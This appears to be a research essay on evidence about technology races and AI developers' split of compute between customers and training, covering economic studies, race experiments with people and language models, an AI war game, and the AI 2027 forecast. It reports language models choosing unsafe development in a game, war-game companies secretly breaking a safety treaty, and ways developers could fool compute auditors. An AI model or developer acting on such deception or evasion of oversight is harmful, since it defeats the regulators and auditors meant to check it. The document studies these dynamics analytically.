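In economists' models of races, competitors who are level try hardest and those far behind ease off. Hill and Stein (2025) point out in *Race to the Bottom* that economists have built many such models but seldom tested them against real races. The best-known studies of real races cover drugs, disk drives, British industry and protein structures. Unlike AI developers, the competitors in these studies could rarely move resources from serving customers to research within days, and presumably few thought that the winner would end the competition. But they knew that someone might beat them, and the studies give some idea of how they responded.

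### Whether drug companies matched their rivals

If companies are racing, one company's research spending should rise when its rivals' spending does. *Racing to Invest* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested this with confidential records from ten large drug companies, which together did about a quarter of the world's drug research. The records covered 20 years and went down to single research programmes, such as the search for one type of antidepressant. Cockburn later described the work in *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection from the Office of Health Economics in London.

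Companies can raise their spending at the same time without racing, because they respond to the same news. If a university discovers a new enzyme pathway, several companies may start work on it whatever the others do. Cockburn and Henderson therefore looked for events that might have prompted all the companies at once. Their most successful method was to treat each year's 100 most cited life-science papers as such events. They then checked whether a company's spending still followed its rivals' after allowing for these papers and for demand.

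Drug companies' research spending hardly responded to their rivals' spending. A company's spending in one year predicted almost all of its spending in the next, and its sales of similar drugs had a small effect. Cockburn's later account reports no correlation with rivals' spending, while the original paper's abstract calls the correlation weak.

Drug companies even seemed to benefit from their rivals' success. A company whose competitors produced 10 percent more important patents per dollar than average produced about 2 percent more itself. In a winner-take-all race, each discovery should instead leave less for everyone else. Cockburn concluded that drug research offers many prizes, so a company can still do well after a rival succeeds.

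The result is weaker evidence against racing than it appears. Cockburn pointed out that a company far behind may give up, in which case spending would not rise together even though the companies were watching each other. The study also covers only drug discovery, not later development, where companies may behave differently. Drug companies tend to keep a programme's funding steady for three to five years, so some managers may have wanted to respond to a rival but had no quick way to do so. An AI developer can move some of its chips within hours, so steady drug budgets are poor evidence that its split of computing power between products and training would stay steady.

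### Leaders and followers in disk drives

The race was clearer in hard disk drives. The firm with the highest storage density could take much of the market from its competitors, according to *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, after allowing for differences in technological opportunity and access to money, and for firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. Rivals' positions probably mattered less in those cases, so this supports the view that rivalry caused the pattern.

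Grossman and Shapiro's model predicts the reverse, that the leader works harder. One likely reason for the difference is that a leader's new product replaces sales it already has. Suppose an established firm earns 10 a year from its current hard drive and would earn 14 from a better one. If nobody else is about to make the better drive, developing it adds only 4. A newcomer has no old sales to lose, so everything it earns from the better drive is a gain. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, calls this the replacement effect.

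Between 1981 and 1998, established disk drive makers were slower to innovate than newcomers, even though the established firms could innovate more cheaply and had strong reasons to get in first. The economist Mitsuru Igami estimated that these firms' reluctance to undercut their own products explained at least 51 percent of the delay.

An established firm may lose this reluctance if it believes a rival is close. If a rival is certain to launch the better drive and cut the firm's profit from 10 to 3, the firm will lose most of its old sales anyway, so launching first is worth 11 to it instead of 4. A leading AI developer might change its mind in the same way. While its lead seems safe, it has good reason to protect its income from customers. Once it expects a rival to reach superintelligence soon, it may think that income will disappear whatever it does.

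Lerner's finding has some support from other industries. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) lists two more studies, by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, in which firms that were behind tried to catch up. The finding also fits the model in Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), in which firms build up knowledge from past research and, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works harder.

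But followers do not always do more. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* examined disk drives from 1977 to 1997 and found that leaders tended to stay ahead once a generation of drives had matured. Small firms broke through mainly by pioneering a new generation or improving a young one. Leaders also seem to have improved their drives more in Wu's figures for 2005 to 2010. Among makers of 2.5-inch laptop drives, firms that already had above-average capacity added about 76 gigabytes a quarter to their largest drive, while the others added about 40. These are raw averages, though, and a firm with larger drives adds more gigabytes for the same percentage improvement.

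Lerner also studied product launches, which are not quite the same as effort. A follower might launch more improvements simply because the leader had already shown what was possible.

### How the distance between firms matters

Lerner compared leaders with the firms behind them. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, focused more on how far apart the firms were. In their model, fierce competition leaves evenly matched firms with thin profits, so each has a strong reason to pull ahead. But it gives a firm that is behind less reason to innovate, because catching up would earn it only a share of those thin profits.

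Together, the two effects produce an inverted U. As competition increases from a low level, innovation rises because level firms try to escape one another. At high levels of competition, most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation falls. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2002) compared the model's predictions with British firms' patents in the United States and found that they matched well. The inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were closer together in technology, as expected if level firms respond most to competition.

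This is the best support here for the prediction that rivals compete hardest when they are evenly matched, but it is indirect. It concerns the general level of competition in an industry and doesn't show what a particular firm did in the month it learned that a rival had caught up.

Later studies of single industries had mixed results. According to Wu, Macieira found an inverted U for both leaders and followers in supercomputers, while Goettler and Gordon found that a monopolist in microprocessors would innovate more than two competing firms. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) found a plateau instead of an inverted U for disk drives between 1996 and 2016, and the plateau's shape varied over time and with firms' productivity.

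In Aghion and colleagues' model, followers are discouraged partly because they expect only to draw level with the leader and then share a market with little profit. An AI developer might instead hope to jump straight into the lead. SpaceX, which rented out its chips while its own models were falling behind, may be a recent example of a follower with little hope of doing so.

### Hurrying when a rival may be close

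Diversion depends on what managers believe about their rivals, which none of these economists could observe. Hill and Stein came closer to testing the effect of such beliefs by assigning them. They asked 309 structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. Some read that the chance of another team doing very similar work was less than 10 percent, and the rest read that it was over 90 percent. Biologists given the low chance said they would need 17 months to finish and submit a paper, while those given the high chance said 11.

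The biologists planned only slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing the analysis. An index of these checks fell by 3.4 percent, which seems too little to save six months. Some may have meant to work longer hours or put other projects aside. Putting projects aside would be the closest parallel in any of these studies to moving chips from products to training, but Hill and Stein did not ask about it.

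People don't always do what they say in a survey, and only about one in ten of the biologists replied. Hill and Stein also examined what scientists had done, using 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that holds dates and objective measures of quality. They estimated each protein's scientific promise by predicting how often other researchers would cite the work, based on what was known about the protein beforehand. Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

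Allowing for size and complexity, which might make promising proteins harder to work with, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that try to cover as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. These groups have less to gain from being first, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. Comparing them with ordinary laboratories suggests that competition saved over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The timing result is weaker because the archive's dates leave out the time spent growing protein crystals, which can be the slowest step.

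The biologists hurried even though losing did them limited harm. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. So people may respond strongly to a rival without thinking that the winner takes everything. The response also seems fairly general. Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and in every field those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner.

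Scientists may also expect more rivals than they have. Biologists put the chance of a competing team at 57 percent for an unpromising project and 72 percent for a promising one. In the archive, only about 8 percent of comparable structures were in a race. That figure is too low because it counts only races in which both teams got close to the end, but the gap is large. AI developers guard their research closely, so they could easily make the same mistake.

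### What carries over to AI developers

The idea that a leader works harder than its followers has the least support, at least where the leader has products to protect. The idea that close rivals work hardest has more. The evidence on distant followers is mixed. Aghion and colleagues' results suggest that they ease off, but Lerner found that followers did more than the leader. Both findings could be right if most of Lerner's followers were close enough to overtake the leader.

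Even where competition increased research, customers did not necessarily lose anything. Lerner counted new products and Aghion and colleagues counted patents. A firm could have produced more of either by borrowing money or hiring staff, without taking resources from existing products, much as AI developers have rented more chips. Cockburn and Henderson measured spending, but only on research, so their results would not show whether a company had cut back on making or selling its existing drugs. The firms Igami studied stood to lose existing sales to their own new products, whereas a developer that diverts compute loses sales much earlier, while still doing the research.

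Hill and Stein found that laboratories put only slightly more people on promising proteins, about 4.75 per structure compared with 4.5, and went faster by accepting lower quality. An AI developer could similarly save time by testing its models less, without taking computing power from its products. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost in rushed protein work, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. A developer might likewise have to repeat a careless training run.

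An AI developer can easily switch chips between products and training, so it could also respond to alarming news the same week and reverse the decision a month later. Its reactions might therefore be stronger and shorter than any in the older evidence.

The AI race differs from earlier technology races most in its prize. Ordinary races can have lasting effects. Thompson and Kuhn found that patent races were common in information technology, and that narrow winners went on to do more follow-on research than narrow losers. But the losers could enter another race. A developer that expected no other race would have more reason to sacrifice its products if it was close behind, and perhaps also if it was far behind, since it would have no later chance to save its money for. The discouragement effect assumes that a follower has a better use for its resources than chasing the leader. A company that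 thought superintelligence would soon make its current business worthless might not have one.

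## Experiments, war games and scenarios of an AI race

No race to superintelligence has yet finished, so researchers have simulated such races. Some pay people to play a short game, and others ask experts to act as companies and governments. Forecasters have also written scenarios of how a race might unfold, including how the leading company would use its chips.

### People in an artificial race

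Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online for a two-player race, and 340 of them finished. Each player played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choice, progress and earnings. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

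Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner, and only a winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the player's group. Choosing Unsafe also earned more in each round. It earned 2.4 points instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 points instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe.

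Under these rules, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so the contest sensitivity, in Gan's terms, is extremely high. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, each ends with 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points.

Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would be more careful at 90. Players' general attitude to risk, measured by their choices among gambles before the race, didn't predict their choices in it. The 10 percent group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, with many more players from South Africa than in the 60 percent group, and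 the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for nationality and other traits.

The rival's last choice seemed to matter more. For a player who was level with the rival and had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance. In their planned analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs of players, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

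The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but the effect was barely statistically significant, and only in one version of the analysis. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose it again if they were behind.

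The game provides little evidence about whether developers would divert compute from products, because Unsafe development is faster and also earns more in every round, whereas a developer that diverts compute starts losing revenue at once. A test of diversion would need the faster option to have a lower payoff. The game also can't produce the discouragement effect. A player with no hope of catching up has no incentive to ease off, because Unsafe still earns more and the loser faces no setback.

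The players' response to a rival's last move is the result most likely to apply to developers moving computing power from products to training, since it doesn't depend on the prize alone. But after every round the players saw exactly what their rival had done, whereas AI developers seldom know how their rivals divide their chips.

### Language models in the same game

A team that included Fernández Domingos and Han then had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 sequences of choices from each of seven models with the 340 from humans. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. The human average was 56 percent.

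Individual people varied far more than repeated runs of one model. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, whereas people hardly changed their behaviour between 60 and 90 percent.

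Telling a model to act as an executive who loved risk, instead of one who avoided it, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Changing the labels on the choices and the story around them could also change what a model did, even though the rules stayed the same.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. In Gan's baseline, however, a developer's research share rises steeply with the number of rivals. The two results don't directly conflict, because adding players to Pham's game also changed the points they could earn in each round.

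It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. If a company asked a language model whether to race, the answer might therefore depend mostly on which model it asked and how it worded the question.

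### A war game with companies and governments

War games give players many more choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two played technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. Four sessions were for AI companies, and most of the others were for universities, think tanks, student groups and training courses. At least 39 sessions included people working in or training for AI development or governance.

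In each turn, a company decided which AI research to pursue and took up to two other actions, such as hiring a rival's researchers or negotiating with a government. Teams committed to their moves before seeing anyone else's and could keep their own moves secret. Research advanced along a chart of technologies that led to "radically transformative AI", which could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

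When all research was public, the companies in the game almost always raced. They favoured projects that would increase their capacity for further research, either directly or by attracting talented staff. This preference is the closest the players came to diverting computing power from products to training. Products appeared mainly as applications that research made possible, and some created problems that governments had to deal with.

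Secrecy and deception were common. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own research. The team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance the frontier until the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. Teams also hacked one another, and the success of secret projects often depended on how well a team could defend itself. Real developers might be just as reluctant to trust a rival's promise not to divert compute, especially since it would be hard to check.

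The games rarely had a single winner. More than one team often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, which would weaken the case for giving up customers to get there first. But the rules made ties likely. Teams moved in turns, so a small lead within a turn could disappear, and the person running the game sometimes announced a decisive breakthrough to everyone.

By their own account, Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They wanted to teach players about the dangers of advanced AI, and they gave the teams victory conditions. Three of the designers ran the sessions, decided what happened when players tried something unexpected, and later wrote the paper with a fourth colleague. The paper relies heavily on their memories, since they had filled in a report form for only 17 of the sessions.

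Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe rules in which a company has an abstract budget but no stock of chips to divide between customers and research. A team could neglect its products without losing the revenue that pays for its compute. The game therefore can't show whether players would have accepted that loss.

The experiments record real choices, though only for small sums, while war games and scenarios record informed judgements about how companies would behave. These judgements can still be useful, because people who know the industry may notice a motive or an opportunity that a formal model leaves out, and a detailed scenario makes their expectations precise enough to check later.

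### The compute forecast in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a forecast of how the leading developer would divide its compute. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) based the 2024 figures on OpenAI and assumed for the exercise that it would stay in the lead. The table gives each use as a percentage of the company's compute. Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

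| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Summer 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fleet, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| External customers | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| Synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
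| Experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Compute for experiments grows the most. Dean reasoned that once AI did much of the researchers' work, the company would have more ideas than it had compute to test. Running the AI researchers takes only 6 percent of compute, because adding more of them would make that shortage worse. Training runs take a smaller share in 2027 because the company keeps improving a model it trained in 2026 and starts no large new pretraining run.

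Customers' share of computing power falls partly because research takes priority. The company also delays releasing its best models in 2027 because they greatly speed up its research. Between 2024 and late 2027, the shares for customers and training runs each fall by 20 percentage points, while the share for experiments rises by 31.

Customers would notice little of this for most of the period because the fleet grows so fast. Their share multiplied by the size of the fleet is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.2 million in the summer of 2027. Their compute falls only in late 2027, by about a tenth, to just under 2 million. It would have reached 4.2 million by then if they had kept their 2026 share.

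The company in the forecast clearly meets the first two tests for diversion, because research gains compute and customers get less than they would have on the earlier path. It is less clear whether a rival is the cause, because a model that makes research much faster would be worth keeping for research even if the company had no rival. Dean labels the last column "racing" because it belongs to the version of the story in which the company doesn't slow down.

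The company in the scenario also gives up unusually little revenue by moving compute to training. Dean expected the company's revenue to triple to $140 billion in 2027 while customers' share of compute fell, because businesses would pay high prices for AI agents that could do the work of remote employees. A developer that couldn't raise the revenue from each chip so quickly would have to give up more revenue to make the same shift.

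### How the forecast has held up

Dean's forecast of the total supply of compute, 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, was good. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running. Dean also forecast that the leading developer's fleet would average 1 million in 2025, which fits OpenAI, whose fleet grew from nearly 400,000 to about 1.74 million during the year. Spending has grown faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast $30 billion for 2026 in one section and $40 billion in another, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion.

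The forecast of how the company would divide its compute has been less accurate. Dean expected customers' share to fall from 33 to 30 percent in 2025, but at OpenAI inference rose from roughly a quarter of compute spending to about half. Anthropic looks closer to the forecast. Dean expected 28 percent for 2026, and Anthropic's paying customers used at most 27 percent in the first half of that year. But Dean's figure covers all external users, and counting Anthropic's free users would add to the 27 percent.

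Dean also seems to have overestimated the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to training runs. The forecast put training runs at 40 percent of all compute in 2024 and experiments at 4 percent, but Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of research spending. The categories don't match exactly, because Dean's training runs could include some that never led to a released model, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If experiments already use most of the research compute, a developer that wanted to run many more of them in 2027 would have less training compute to move to them and might have to take more compute from customers.

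The largest changes in the forecast come in 2027, so events up to December 2026 can't show whether it was right about them. Dean called the section on shares "a best guess not an informed forecast". Gan's model can't independently confirm the forecast, because Gan took the length of the takeoff period from the same group.

### A proposed minimum for customers

By 2026 the AI Futures Project was proposing rules that would prevent the shift it had forecast. In July it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Later that month, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The AI Futures Project responded about a week later with several ideas for American regulation.

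One idea in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to set minimum shares for two uses of compute. In the group's example, each frontier developer would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve external customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Setting the minimum for customers at 100 percent would amount to a pause.

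In Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute at the start of the takeoff period would lengthen the period from 18 months to about 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute, and with the resulting 10 percent, the formula gives about 28 months. Moving all the customers' compute to research would shorten the period by only 3.4 months. The effects are so unequal because, when research has a small share of compute, each further cut adds more time than the last.

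Customers could probably use the extra capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes demand for AI models' output as growing much faster than supply in May 2026. A developer might still have to lower its prices to sell 70 percent of its compute, which would reduce its earnings from each chip.

A minimum restricts a company only if it would otherwise give customers less. The AI Futures Project doesn't forecast how developers would divide their compute without the rule, so readers have to infer what it expects. The 70 percent figure alone is weak evidence, because OpenAI was already well below it in 2025 without any known diversion. *AI 2027* provides more direct evidence, because a developer that followed Dean's forecast until late 2027 would have to give customers more than five times as much compute as it had planned in order to comply with the rule.

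The group seems to expect developers to want research compute badly enough to cheat, judging by the enforcement it proposes. It would prefer auditors with extensive access to each company, though it thinks staff interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough. The auditors would have to check that the customers were real. A developer could pay another company to generate training data with the developer's models, then buy the data back, so that chips counted as serving a customer were actually doing research. The group would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outsiders and from training on their customers' data.

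Developers could use the same trick to hide diversion today, when no such rule exists. An enforced minimum could prevent the loss that two evenly matched developers both suffer in the earlier example, but only if each believed that the auditors would catch the other breaking the rule.
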